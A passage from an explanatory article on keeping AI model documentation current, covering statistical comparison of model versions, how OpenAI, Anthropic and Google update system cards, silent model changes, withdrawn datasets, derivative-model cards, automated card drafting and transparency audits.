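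If the shop runs both versions on the same 500 requests, it doesn't need 2,000 for each. The shop's change note has enough information to fill in this table.

| | B completes the request | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A completes the request | 430 | 20 |
| A fails | 5 | 45 |

The two versions had the same result on 475 requests, which don't help to show which version is better. On the other 25, A won 20 times and B won 5 times. If the versions were equally good, each should win about half. The test for this, named after the psychologist Quinn McNemar, is:

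z = (requests only A completes − requests only B completes) ÷ √(their total)

Here z is 15 ÷ √25, or 3, about the same as with 2,000 separate requests for each version. Using the same requests for both versions helps because an unusually hard sample lowers both scores, so its effect mostly cancels out of the difference.

Comparing two versions request by request helps more when they agree more often. Two unrelated models with scores of 90% and 87% would disagree on about 102 of the 500 requests, and z would fall back to 1.5. Two versions of the same model usually make many of the same mistakes, so the gain should be larger. A change note should therefore give the two counts of disagreements as well as the two percentages, because readers can't work out the counts from the percentages.

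Language models also vary from run to run, so version A would give different results on some requests if the shop ran it twice. A second run is an easy way to learn how many differences are normal. It also helps to read the newly failing requests. If most of the 20 involve two delivery addresses, the shop has found a specific fault it can work around.

The shop can't keep the same 500 requests forever, because it has promised to delete customers' chats after two years. Each time it replaces some of the requests, it should run the current version of the tool on both the old set and the new one. If that version scores 87% on the old set and 89% on the new one, the new set is probably slightly easier, and the shop won't mistake the difference for progress. Replacing requests also makes it harder for developers to tune the tool to the test, deliberately or not.

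### OpenAI's comparisons between versions

In May 2025 OpenAI opened its Safety Evaluations Hub, a web page that listed several models' results on tests of harmful content, jailbreaks (prompts meant to bypass a model's safeguards), hallucinations and conflicting instructions. OpenAI said that a system card describes a model at launch, but that it would update the hub periodically.

OpenAI also publishes addenda. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the 15 August and 3 October 2025 versions of ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI had worked with more than 170 mental health experts on the October version, mainly to improve its replies to people in distress. The first three rows below show the share of replies that did not break OpenAI's rules.

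| Test | 15 August | 3 October |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 0.273 | 0.926 |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.507 | 0.976 |
| Extremism | 0.933 | 0.925 |
| SimpleQA: correct answers | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| SimpleQA: hallucinations | 0.49 | 0.52 |

The first two tests didn't exist when OpenAI released the August version, so OpenAI later ran them on it. This is good practice, because a score on a new test means little without an earlier version to compare it with. But OpenAI built the tests around conversations that its existing models handled badly. The August version was bound to score poorly on them, so the gaps between the two versions' scores probably exaggerate how much ordinary conversations improved. The addendum came out on 27 October, more than three weeks after the new version, and until then people were using the new version while the published results were for the August one.

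The retest formulas can be applied to the fall from 46% to 44% on SimpleQA, a set of about 4,000 short factual questions. Both versions presumably answered the same questions, so the fall is significant if they differed in correctness on fewer than roughly 1,670 of them, or 42%. If they had answered separate sets of 4,000, z would be 1.8, just short of significance. Even two unrelated models with those scores would differ on only about half the questions, and two versions of one model should differ on far fewer. The October version was therefore probably a little worse at factual questions. Rounding leaves some doubt, because the unrounded difference could be anywhere from one to three points. OpenAI could have removed this doubt by publishing the number of questions that only one version got right.

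Whether an update looks like progress can depend on which earlier version it is compared with. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) compares the new Instant model with both the August and October versions of GPT-5 Instant. The new model did better than the August version on every test of harmful content, but slightly worse than the October version on four of them, including mental health.

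In August 2026 OpenAI did something similar for GPT-5.6 Sol, which replaced GPT-5.5 Instant for paying users of ChatGPT. The next table shows results from long simulated conversations about self-harm.

| Version | Messages that followed OpenAI's rules |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Instant, original | 83.9% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, May update | 85.2% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, June update | 96.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August | 90.1% |

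Sol is six points better than the original GPT-5.5 Instant but nearly seven points worse than the version it replaced. The share of messages that broke the rules tripled, from 3.3% to 9.9%, which OpenAI reported as a statistically significant regression. A card should compare a new model with the version it replaces, and preferably with an older one as well, because several small declines in a row can each be mistaken for noise.

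OpenAI added that it had seen no increase in bad replies about self-harm when it tried the new model on live traffic. But bad replies are so rare that a short live trial can't measure them well. If one reply in 10,000 is bad, a trial of 50,000 replies will contain about five, and a rise to eight could easily be chance. OpenAI warned of "wide error bars" on its live results for GPT-5.1. The trial of Sol is reassuring only if it was large, and OpenAI doesn't give its size alongside the claim.

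Offline tests can be small too. In the same results, the six scores for extremism are all 0.943, 0.925 or 0.906, which are the scores that 50, 49 and 48 passes out of 53 would produce. If the test does have 53 conversations, the fall of almost four points between the June update and Sol comes from two conversations. OpenAI correctly treats this as no significant change, but readers could see why more easily if the table gave the number of conversations.

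### Does a chain of addenda give one current account?

The August release left two versions of GPT-5.6 Sol in use under one name. OpenAI said it had tuned the new version for everyday chats, so only the Chat part of ChatGPT would use it, while Work and the coding agent Codex kept the earlier one. OpenAI's documentation clearly labels them the August and July versions, but its tables on harmful content, mental health and medical questions compare the August version with older chat models and leave out the July version. A company whose staff use both Chat and Codex can't learn from those tables how the two versions differ.

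The record for GPT-6 Luna, a smaller model in the next family, is harder to piece together. OpenAI added an appendix on Luna to the GPT-6 Astra card on 22 September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) followed on 7 October, when ChatGPT began to switch to new versions of both models. By late November, OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page also listed an addendum, dated 29 October, for an update to Luna. Someone who wants to know how Luna behaves must find three documents published within six weeks and work out which one covers the version they use.

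Skipping one of these documents could matter. 华尔街见闻's *GPT-6今起免费用，拒答变少，话变多了* (2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site, reported a result from the October document about users under 18. On a test of whether the model encourages teenagers to depend on it emotionally, Luna's score fell from 0.927 for GPT-5.6 to 0.734 for GPT-6, so its failure rate rose from about 7% to 27%. OpenAI makes this test deliberately hard, but a school that had approved Luna based on the August results would want to know about the drop.

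The same article reports that Luna's average answer on a test of medical questions grew from 2,920 to 5,289 characters. Longer answers can score higher because they mention more of the points graders look for, so OpenAI adjusts for length. The adjustment on this test is 1.47 points for every 500 characters above 2,000. If OpenAI kept that rule, it took about 2.7 points off the old version's score and 9.7 off the new one's. Longer answers also take longer to read and cost more when customers pay by the token, so a change note should record the increase in length even if the price list is the same.

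OpenAI warns that scores in older cards are generally not comparable with those in newer ones, because its tests, policies and grading methods change. It also sometimes drops a test, as it did in the Astra card with two tests of hidden malicious instructions on which recent models had scored almost perfectly. To allow comparison, OpenAI includes the latest versions of earlier models in each new table. This works well for the models it includes, but outsiders can repeat the comparison only while those older models are still available in the same versions.

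The type of document also doesn't show how big a change is. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers a new model, GPT-6.1 Terra. Three weeks later, OpenAI published a full card for GPT-6.2, the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026).

A chain of addenda preserves the history but doesn't give the reader one current account. Overwriting the card does the opposite. The change log at the top of the Astra card is a reasonable compromise, with six dated entries in the card's first four weeks. According to one entry, OpenAI revised Astra's scores on HealthBench, a medical test, because it had misconfigured the original runs. But the entry includes neither the old scores nor the new ones. A hospital that had copied the old figure into a purchasing report would know it was wrong, but would have to find its own copy of the old card to see by how much.

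Readers would benefit most from a single page for each version in service, with every current result, a log of old and new values, and links to archived copies. Developers would have to repeat material that an addendum can leave out, although software can do some of the copying.

### How Anthropic and Google handle updates

In August 2025, Anthropic documented Claude Opus 4.1 in an addendum to the Claude 4 system card, but it gave Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 their own complete card. A complete card keeps the information in one document, but this one is 212 pages long, and returning readers have to search it for what is new. Anthropic also corrects cards after publication. For example, it fixed the mislabelled figures in the Fable 5 card.

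Google DeepMind's model cards are much shorter, and its index shows when each card was last updated, so old ones are easy to spot. But the cards often refer readers to earlier models' cards for important fields. A reader of the Gemini Robotics ER 2 card has to follow two such references to find the known limitations. As with a chain of addenda, the reader needs several documents, but here the new one is incomplete without the old ones. This also creates a risk for Google, because an edit to the Gemini 3 Flash card silently changes the information that readers get through two other cards.

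The shop could write cards that are short like Google's and complete like Anthropic's, and keep a dated log like OpenAI's. Perhaps 20 facts about its tool can change, so copying them all into each new card would take minutes.

### "Latest" labels and silent changes

Many providers let customers request a model by a general name, or by one ending in "latest", and the provider chooses which version answers. Customers get improvements automatically, but a new version may also score lower, for example 87% instead of 90%. Anthropic's documentation in 2025 promised that a model identifier containing a date would always refer to the same model, and advised customers to use such identifiers in finished products. A card that reports results for a "latest" label should at least give the test date and the version the label pointed to that day.

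A date in a model's name does not always guarantee which version users will get. In May 2025 Google released a new preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro and redirected requests for the 25 March preview to it. Google presented this as a convenience, since developers would get the better model without changing their code. But software that requested the March version by date now received the May version, and anyone trying to reproduce a March result would have failed without an obvious reason.

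In the best-known study of such changes, from July 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, after many users had complained that ChatGPT was getting worse. They asked the models whether each of 500 numbers was prime, and GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%. When they asked for short programs, the share of GPT-4's answers that ran exactly as written fell from 52% to 10%.

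Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, objected that these results showed a change in behaviour, not a loss of ability. All 500 numbers were prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100%. Narayanan and Kapoor tried composite numbers and found that the March version called nearly all of those prime too. The June version usually answered "not prime". Neither version was working the problem out, and only the default guess had changed. In a later version of the study, Chen and colleagues used a mixture of prime and composite numbers, and accuracy fell from 84% for the March version to 51% for the June version.

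The programs' failures had a similar explanation. The June version often put formatting marks around its code, which kept the raw text from running. The study did not check whether the code itself was correct.

The objection is right about what the study measured, and it's a good argument for including both kinds of answer in a yes-or-no retest. But the changes weren't harmless. A company whose software ran GPT-4's answers directly would have seen most of them fail in June, whatever the model was capable of. A few lines of code can remove formatting marks but can't restore a lost skill, so a good change note would state which kind of change the developer found.

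A customer can watch for silent changes by running a fixed set of requests every week. Suppose the refund tool normally completes 190 of 200 test requests, and one week it completes 180. If 12 requests newly fail and 2 newly pass, z is about 2.7. That is above a limit of 1.96, but in a year of weekly tests that limit would produce two or three false alarms even if nothing changed. The shop could wait for a z above 3, or rerun the test the same day and act only if the fall is still there.

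Outside trackers can also catch unannounced edits to the documents, but they produce many trivial alerts. For example, ConductAtlas flagged a change to the GPT-5.5 card's page in September 2026 that affected only the list of related articles, and rated it low in severity. Developers could save readers from sorting through such alerts by logging each substantive edit.

### When a dataset changes or disappears

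Correcting a test can also make a model's scores out of date. The 2026 revision of FrontierMath, which addressed errors in 42% of the problems in its first three tiers, is an extreme case. The owner of each affected card should rerun the test, or regrade the saved answers if they are available and only the answer key has changed. Until then, the card should say that the score comes from the old version, because a reader who sees "FrontierMath" beside two scores will assume that both models took the same version.

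Model cards also need updating when a training dataset is withdrawn. In December 2023 researchers at Stanford University reported that LAION-5B, a list of more than five billion links to images on the web, included links to child sexual abuse material. LAION, the German non-profit behind the list, took it offline and in August 2024 published a version without 2,236 suspect links. Neither step changed the models already trained on the original, so their cards should name the original version, report the withdrawal, and state whether the developer has retrained the model or taken other steps.

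Copies and subsets of a dataset often stay in use after it is withdrawn. In 2020 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology withdrew 80 Million Tiny Images, whose labels included racist slurs, and asked people to delete their copies. But researchers went on using CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two of the most widely used image recognition tests, which are small, relabelled subsets of it. The faults in the original may not affect these subsets, but readers could check more easily if the datasheets for all three linked to one another.

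A dataset's creators should leave its datasheet online after they remove the data. The datasheet should say when and why the data was withdrawn, ask users to delete their copies if necessary, and list known datasets derived from it. Otherwise, someone who finds an old copy on another website has no way to learn what is wrong with it. Labeled Faces in the Wild announces changes by email, which reaches people who signed up but not those who got the data from a colleague. A notice in the metadata file distributed with the data would reach more of these users.

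### Cards for derivative models

The card for a derivative model has to be updated when either the derivative or its parent changes. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* traced these family relationships among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. One family, descended from IBM's Granite 3.1, has 147 models over five generations. If IBM found a fault in the original, a warning might have to pass through four developers to reach users of the youngest models.

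When a parent model and its derivative both have cards, the parent's is on average about twice as long, a difference of around 5,000 characters. This average probably gives famous parents more weight, because a model with 500 derivatives counts in 500 pairs, and large companies' flagship models tend to have long cards. Even so, someone who chooses a derivative will usually have less to read about it than about its parent.

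If a developer has only compressed a model to fit on a laptop, a short card that links to the parent model's card and reports how compression changed the scores could be enough. But about 30% of the derivative models' cards contain a phrase such as "automatically generated", which suggests that many developers publish whatever their training software produces. Such text may list the training settings accurately, but the developer still has to add the model's purpose and its out-of-scope uses.

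Licence entries also change between generations. In about 15% of the 320,000 parent–derivative pairs whose licences the study compared, the two models have different licences. Most of the changes are from restrictive licences towards permissive ones, and some appear to conflict with the parent's terms. For example, Google's Gemma licence forbids certain uses, such as generating pornography, yet derivatives of Gemma models often carry the Apache or MIT licence, neither of which restricts how the model is used. A company that relied on the derivative's card could break the terms of the parent's licence without having seen them.

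Derivatives also list fewer languages than their parents, and the lists drift towards English. Some of these models may have lost their other languages during fine-tuning, while others may still handle them well but have been tested only in English. A Spanish-speaking customer needs to know which it is, so the card should distinguish "worse in Spanish than the parent" from "not tested in Spanish".

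If the shop fine-tunes a downloaded model on its old chats, the new model's card should name the parent's exact version, describe the chats and the training method, and put the parent's score beside the new one for each test the shop reruns. The card should also include tests of behavior the shop didn't mean to change, such as refusing to reveal another customer's address, because fine-tuning can damage one ability while improving another. It should list the parent's remaining results as untested on the new model. The shop also needs to subscribe to updates from the parent's developer, because nobody will send it corrections automatically and its copy will keep any fault the developer later fixes in the original.

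## Software that drafts and updates cards

Much of the work of keeping a card current is copying facts, which software can do from saved records. Software can also use a language model to draft prose, and can block a release when the card is incomplete or out of date.

| Task | What the software works from | What it can add to the card |
|---|---|---|
| Copying facts | Records saved during training and testing | Version, data counts, settings, scores and error rates by group |
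| Drafting prose | Papers, code and settings files | A first attempt at any field, which may be wrong |
| Checking a release | The finished card and a list of rules | Nothing, but it can reject the card |

### Why hand-written cards fall behind

Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde (2026), in *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production*, reviewed 44 studies of how developers put principles such as fairness and accountability into practice. They describe "code–document drift", in which a card that developers write by hand after finishing the model can soon be out of date because the data, code and settings keep changing. The people who have the information for the card also work in different teams and differ in technical knowledge. At the shop, an engineer who shortens the system prompt may not know that the card lists the prompt's rules.

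When a card falls out of date, the errors do the most harm in the fields for limitations and intended uses. Readers can check a version number against the product, but they can't tell from the card whether a stated limitation is still current.

### Copying facts from records

Google released the Model Card Toolkit, the best-known tool for copying facts into cards, in July 2020. It worked with TensorFlow Extended (TFX), Google's software for running the steps of a machine-learning project, which logged each step in a database. The toolkit read this database, filled in a structured form and turned the form into a web page (Fang and Miao, 2020, *Introducing the Model Card Toolkit for Easier Model Transparency Reporting*).

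According to TensorFlow's *Model Card* documentation, the toolkit took the model's name and version from the training run. It used the datasets to chart how many examples fell into each group, and the evaluation to chart results by group. The author still had to write the intended use, limitations, trade-offs and ethical considerations.

The toolkit's last release came out in April 2023, according to piwheels' *model-card-toolkit* page. In *Model Card Toolkit is now part of TFX Addons*, codesue announced that Google had handed the project to a volunteer group. Its code has been read-only since 27 September 2024. One likely reason for the toolkit's decline is that the automatic copying worked only for TFX users, while everyone else got an empty form.

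Automatic card generation has continued without the toolkit, and Hugging Face hosts many cards made this way. A newer tool, the Patra Model Card Toolkit, captures some descriptive fields semi-automatically and checks that the card fits a fixed format. It can also record that one model is a revision of another, which would help readers trace a fault through a family of models.

These tools can copy only facts that someone recorded. Nirujan and colleagues cite a study by Foalem and colleagues of 85 open-source projects that used software libraries for fairness, privacy or explaining a model's decisions. Even these developers mostly logged ordinary training and system figures, and rarely results for separate groups. A tool connected to their logs would produce a tidy card without the results by group that Mitchell and colleagues considered central. The shop's developers should therefore make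 their test program save results by group before they install a card-writing tool.

### DocML: prompts during development

Bhat, Coursey and colleagues (2022), in *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation*, tried to get developers to write more of the card themselves. They had found that calling a document a "model card" does little to make it more informative. Hugging Face puts that label on every model's description, but those descriptions were about as informative as ones on GitHub that never mentioned model cards.

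Their tool, DocML, shows the card in a panel beside the code in JupyterLab, a program in which data scientists write code and notes in one document, called a notebook. The panel lists the card's sections, explains each one when the developer points at it, and links to good examples. If the developer tries to export a card with empty sections, DocML lists them and suggests filling them in.

DocML also links sections of the card to the code they describe. It identifies stages such as data cleaning and model training from calls to four common code libraries, and the developer can correct any errors. Someone who later changes the training code can find the matching section of the card, but still has to rewrite it.

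Bhat and colleagues tested DocML with 16 people, half of whom worked without it. Each participant received a notebook and a poor model card that contradicted the notebook in three places. They had about 20 minutes to choose a model and complete its card, and another 20 to build a new model and update the card. Those with DocML thought more deliberately about ethics and the context of the model's development.

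Bhat and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment could not show whether DocML's reminders work in ordinary use, because they had just told both groups about model cards. A developer who sees the same panel every day for a year may stop noticing it.

### Drafting with a language model

Early attempts to automate drafting relied on extracting facts from papers. *Using Large Language Models to Enrich the Documentation of Datasets* (Giner-Miguelez, Gómez and Cabot, 2024) tested two models on 12 papers about datasets. GPT-3.5 was right 81% of the time and Flan-UL2 69%, though GPT-3.5 was more likely to invent things.

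*Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (Toma, Grewal and Bezemer, 2026) tested two newer tools on 48 models with long, popular cards on Hugging Face. MCTidy rearranges an existing card to fit a standard template. To check it, the researchers broke each original card into single facts, a median of 69 per card, and looked for each one in the new version. The median card kept 93.8% of its facts, but the worst kept 47.9%.

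MCTidy was supposed to add nothing, yet about 10% of the sections contained invented or misread material. The worst fields were intended users and ethical considerations, each with errors in 15 of the 48 cards. MCTidy tended to add users the developer had never named, in lists such as "researchers, developers, businesses, and educators". In ten cards, it copied the template's instructions for the ethics section as if they were the answer.

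MCGenie writes a card from scratch. The researchers removed the existing card and gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the model's other files and any paper about the model. They told Gemini to cite a source for every fact and to write "Insufficient information" in any field for which it lacked evidence. The table shows, for some of the fields, how many of the 48 cards had no information.

| Field | Original cards | Generated cards |
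|---|---|---|
| Training datasets | 3 | 17 |
| Caveats | 3 | 12 |
| Licence | 14 | 25 |
| Ethical considerations | 13 | 15 |
| Out-of-scope uses | 19 | 16 |
| Decision threshold | 45 | 33 |

The blanks in the generated cards are mostly a good sign, because MCGenie could have filled them with invented information. They also show how much of the information existed only in the original cards, which the researchers had removed. Papers were the most useful source. When Toma and colleagues generated cards without the papers for the 26 models that had them, 19 of the new cards listed no out-of-scope uses and 18 listed no ethical considerations.

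By the researchers' measure, 26 of the 48 generated cards (54%) were entirely correct. The other 22 had between one and three wrong sections each, and about 2% of all sections were wrong. Most errors were details that didn't match the cited source, such as the size of a dataset. Some sources also conflicted. For the speech recogniser Whisper large-v3, the model's settings file lists 128 audio channels, but MCGenie copied the figure of 80 from the paper, a mistake a person could easily make too.

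The April 2026 benchmark *MetaGAI* is much larger, with 2,541 sets of documents, each containing a paper, a GitHub page and a Hugging Face page. Several language models combined the three documents in each set into a reference card. Ten models then tried to write the card from the paper alone. Three other models rated a sample of 500 cards from 1 to 5 for faithfulness to the source, relevance, accuracy, consistency and usefulness.

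The highest-scoring model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, averaged 4.55 on model cards and 4.30 on data cards, but it left out about 21% of the fields in the reference model cards and about 30% of those in the reference data cards. Across all ten models, basic details and performance figures were the most complete, while ethics and maintenance were less than half complete. Papers contain little information about either, particularly for datasets.

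### How reliable are the accuracy figures?

People checked MCTidy's output against the original cards, so its results are fairly trustworthy. The evidence that 54% of MCGenie's cards are fully correct is weaker. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged the cards, with GPT-5 settling disagreements, so Gemini was evaluating its own output. A section counted as wrong only if two judges said so, and nobody checked by hand for errors the judges had missed, so the true share could well be lower.

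*MetaGAI* has a similar problem. The winning Qwen model had also picked out the evidence for the reference cards, and one of the three judges was a larger Qwen model, both of which could have helped it. The judges didn't agree closely either. The correlations between their scores ranged from 0.10 to 0.54, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Two human experts who rated 100 cards agreed only moderately, at 0.44, so part of the difficulty is that people want different things from a card.

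A tool can also get a high quality rating while leaving large gaps. GPT-5-Mini averaged 4.28 for quality on model cards but covered only 22% of the reference fields. Anyone choosing a drafting tool needs both figures.

Newer models have replaced most of those in the two studies, and they probably copy numbers more accurately. But even a better model can't report a test nobody ran or a decision nobody made. *MetaGAI* recommends treating generated cards as drafts for a person to review. MCGenie's citations speed up that review by pointing the reviewer to the source of each figure.

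### Blocking a release

DocML lets developers ignore its warning, but a release check doesn't. The developer writes the requirements as rules that software can run, and the release system applies them each time someone tries to put a new version into service. Nirujan and colleagues describe a "fail-closed" design, in which missing evidence blocks the release instead of letting it through. Here is how it might work for version B of the shop's refund tool:

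| Rule | What the check finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Every required field has an entry | Out-of-scope uses is empty | Block |
| The card and the release name the same version | The card says A and the release is B | Block |
| Each test is newer than the last change that affects it | The refund test ran on 14 October and the prompt changed on 3 November | Block |
| The responsible manager has approved the intended use | The head of customer service approved it on 5 November | Pass |

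A checksum works better than a name for the second rule. The third rule can use the shop's list of what to recheck after each kind of change.

Applying every rule to every tool would waste time. Some designs in the review require fairness tests and human approval only for high-risk systems. The shop could use the full list for the refund tool and a shorter one for a tool that suggests product names.

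Like the NeurIPS validator, a release check can't measure the quality of an entry, so a developer in a hurry can get past it with "N/A". The check can also delay an urgent security fix, so the shop should let one senior person override it and record the reason. There is little evidence that these systems improve cards. Nirujan and colleagues found many proposed designs and prototypes but few long-term tests in production.

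### Templates that follow common practice

Software can also help revise the template itself. Bajcsy and Keyrouz (2026), in *Toward Reusability of AI Models Using Dynamic Updates of AI Documentation*, argue that standard templates lag behind the field because committees are slow to revise them. They propose regularly comparing a template with the cards on Hugging Face, especially those of the most downloaded and most liked models. People would then decide which differences call for a change.

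They tried this on a draft standard from a consortium run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), using about 1.58 million cards. The comparison suggested that the draft could cover metric definitions, types of licence and links to further information in more detail.

Popularity is a good guide only if models with better cards get more downloads. Bajcsy and Keyrouz ranked models by downloads and by how many words their cards shared with the NIST draft. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.31 in a sample of 16 models, which could easily be chance, and 0.33 in a sample of 100. Among the most popular models it was −0.04. The 0.33 may partly reflect length, because longer cards usually share more words with any template. Bajcsy and Keyrouz accept that people download models for many reasons besides documentation, including performance and hardware requirements.

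Their word counts also cover all 1.58 million cards, so they show what is common overall, not what the cards of popular models contain. The two most frequent words were "information" and "needed", probably because Hugging Face's template marks blank fields "More Information Needed". The counting may also be faulty, since the list of words that supposedly never appear in any card includes "available" and "capabilities", which is very hard to believe.

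A template based closely on popular models' cards could leave out important fields. Of Toma and colleagues' 48 cards, all from the top 1,000 models on Hugging Face, 45 had no decision threshold and 44 had no results for combinations of factors. Some of these models generate text or images and don't need a threshold. But a template without either field would have no place to report errors like those for older men in the smile detector's card. CRAI-MCF carries the same risk because it weights each item by how often projects include it.

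Popular cards are a better guide to what a template should add than to what it should remove. Toma and colleagues added sections on how to use a model and how much memory it needs, which the 2019 template lacked. Decisions about what to remove should depend on what readers need.

### Does automation defeat the purpose?

Gebru and colleagues say that the process of creating a datasheet "is not intended to be automated", because the questions should make creators think while they can still change their plans. A program that writes the datasheet after the data has been collected can't have that effect, even if the datasheet is accurate.

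But they expect most creators to write datasheets only if the task fits into their existing work, and making it fit may require new tools. The objection is therefore much stronger for some fields than for others.

| Field | What software can supply | What a person has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Version, dates and data counts | The whole entry | Nothing, apart from occasional checks |
| Test results | Scores, error rates and intervals | Which groups and conditions to test |
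| Decision threshold | The current value and the error rates at other values | Which errors matter more |
| Data collection and consent | Dates, sources and the wording people agreed to | Whether to collect the data at all |
| Intended and out-of-scope uses | Conditions in which the model did badly | Which uses to support |
| Risks | Past incidents and complaints | Which risks are acceptable |

Software can fill in facts such as the number of images in a dataset, since people learn little by typing 13,233 into a field and may mistype it. A person should decide whether a tool may refuse refunds without human approval, because someone has to answer for the consequences. A language model can write a sentence about acceptable risk without anyone at the shop having accepted that risk.

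MCTidy's mistakes support the same conclusion, since it made up content most often in the fields for intended users and ethics. A fluent draft might also discourage thought, because an entry like "Researchers, developers, businesses, and educators" looks finished, and a busy reviewer could easily approve it. Neither 2026 study tested how often reviewers catch such entries.

It would be safer for software to leave these fields blank and show the relevant evidence beside them, such as the refund tool's failures on orders with two delivery addresses. The developers would then have to decide what to do about those orders.

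## How complete published documentation is, and which laws require it

Many model cards leave out the information buyers need most, whether developers write them by hand or have software draft them. Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) made the largest count of cards in *What's documented in AI?*. They found cards for 32,111 (43%) of the 74,970 models on Hugging Face in October 2022. The models with cards accounted for 90.5% of downloads.

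The researchers' software then searched each card for keywords that indicate standard sections.

| Section | All 32,111 cards | 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Even the sections that existed often contained little. Only 26.9% of the evaluation sections, or about 4% of all the cards, gave results such as an F1 score, and most of those results were averages over a whole test. Of the sections on uses, 8.1% included warnings about misuse. Training software had generated about 85% of the environmental sections from a template.

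The true rates may be somewhat higher, because a keyword search misses unusual headings. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) later found evaluation material under 52 section names and usage advice under 97.

Nearly all popular models now have a card. When Toma and colleagues collected 1,000 of the most popular models on Hugging Face for their drafting study, 993 had one. But of the 926 cards in English, only 231 had at least 1,000 words of description, not counting code.

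### Thirteen companies, 100 questions

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies instead of individual cards. In the third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) checked whether 13 companies had disclosed each of 100 items about their main model. Seven companies submitted their own reports, and the researchers compiled the other six from public sources with help from an AI agent. Two people scored each item separately and agreed 89.4% of the time. Every company could respond before the scores became final.

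| Area | Items | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Data, labour and computing power used to build the model | 34 | 9.2 (27%) |
| The model, its tests and its release | 30 | 13.8 (46%) |
| Use, monitoring and effects after release | 36 | 17.8 (49%) |

The average total was about 41. IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. No company adequately reported the overlap between its training data and its tests, so readers can't tell how much of a high benchmark score comes from memorisation.

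The 2024 average was 58, and Wan and colleagues conclude that transparency has declined. But only nine of the 100 items stayed the same, and the researchers made some of the others stricter. In 2024, for example, a company earned a point for broadly describing its model's abilities, while in 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained the model for. The two averages, like scores on two versions of a benchmark, are therefore not directly comparable.

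Some of the decline is real, though. AI21 Labs disclosed its training run's computing power, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024, but not in 2025. The number of companies willing to write a report also fell from 14 to 7.

A company's score depends partly on how much effort it puts into answering. On average, companies clarified or corrected 19 items after seeing their first scores, and their totals rose by nearly ten points. A low score may mean that a company is secretive or that nobody there had time to answer the questions. One company that declined to take part said its team was too busy.

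### Why xAI scored 14 in one audit and about 80 in another

Mamirov and colleagues automated their audit of 50 models. Software searched the web for each model's documentation, and three language models voted on whether the documentation covered each topic in detail, mentioned it or left it out. The audit cost less than $3 in total.

The scoring gives extra weight to safety, with safety tests and severe risks accounting for 45 of the 100 points. The biggest gaps were in those areas. Each topic below is worth four points per model, so the 50 models together could lose at most 200 points on a topic.

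| Topic | Points lost out of 200 |
|---|---|
| Deceptive behaviour | 148 |
| Hallucinations | 124 |
| Child safety tests | 116 |

xAI scores about 80% in the Atlas, among the best results of any company, but only 14 out of 100 in the Index. The models assessed may explain part of the difference, since the Index assessed Grok 3 and the Atlas researchers also reviewed documentation for the newer Grok 4.1. The questions probably matter more. The Index devotes 34 points to the resources used to build a model, compared with 20 in the Atlas for data, hardware, software and energy. A company that writes at length about refusals and attacks, but very little about its data, will score much higher in the Atlas than in the Index.

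The Atlas may also overstate how complete documentation is, because language models judged the evidence themselves. Wan and colleagues' AI agent found useful documents that people had missed, but it also returned passages that only looked relevant, which experts had to remove.

### What a completeness score can't show

All these audits check whether an entry exists and, at best, how detailed it is, but not whether it is accurate. If the shop's card gave an inflated recall of 95% because a tester had accidentally included training messages in the test, every audit would still count the entry as complete.

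The Atlas could score a model for less than six cents because reading a card is cheap. Checking a card's accuracy requires repeating the tests, which could cost hundreds of thousands of dollars for a large collection of results such as Every Eval Ever. Many reruns would probably also involve guesswork, since the Evaluation Cards audit found that most published results lack basic settings.

An entry can also be accurate without being useful. In the Index, a company that doesn't know how much energy its training used can earn the point by saying so and naming the cloud provider that does know. This is fair to the company, which can't publish a figure it doesn't have, but readers still don't learn how much energy was used.

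In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) tried to measure directly how useful the training data summaries required by European law are. They used 242 questions about whether each summary was clear, complete, consistent, correct, accessible and understandable. Two of the three are from the AI Accountability Lab, which later reviewed Anthropic's summary for Claude Opus 5.

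| Document | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus (Swiss AI Initiative) | 93% | 97% |
| Bria 3.2 (Bria AI) | 87% | 95% |
| SmolLM3 (Hugging Face) | 83% | 86% |
| Bielik v3 (SpeakLeash) | 88% | 71% |
| Phi-4 (Microsoft) | 33% | 25% |

Bielik's summary lost some marks for transparency because it referred readers to other documents for details of its public datasets. Its lower usefulness score came mainly from the sections on scraped data and data processing. The clearest example of an empty answer was in Microsoft's file, where the company answered a question about whether it had used public data with "Microsoft follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". A word count or a check for blanks would accept that answer. But Microsoft didn't label the file as its legal summary, so it may not have intended it as one.

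Bria's high score also needs careful interpretation, because the company trained only on licensed data. The official template calls for relatively little information about such data, so Bria had few difficult questions to answer.

### Do readers choose differently after reading a card?

Liang and colleagues ran one of the few experiments on the effect of model cards. One of the researchers, a Hugging Face employee, wrote cards of about 600 words for 42 popular models that had no card or a very short one. Each card took about 40 minutes to write. The researchers compared the models' downloads in the three weeks before and after the new cards were added, and did the same for 92 similar models whose cards they did not change.

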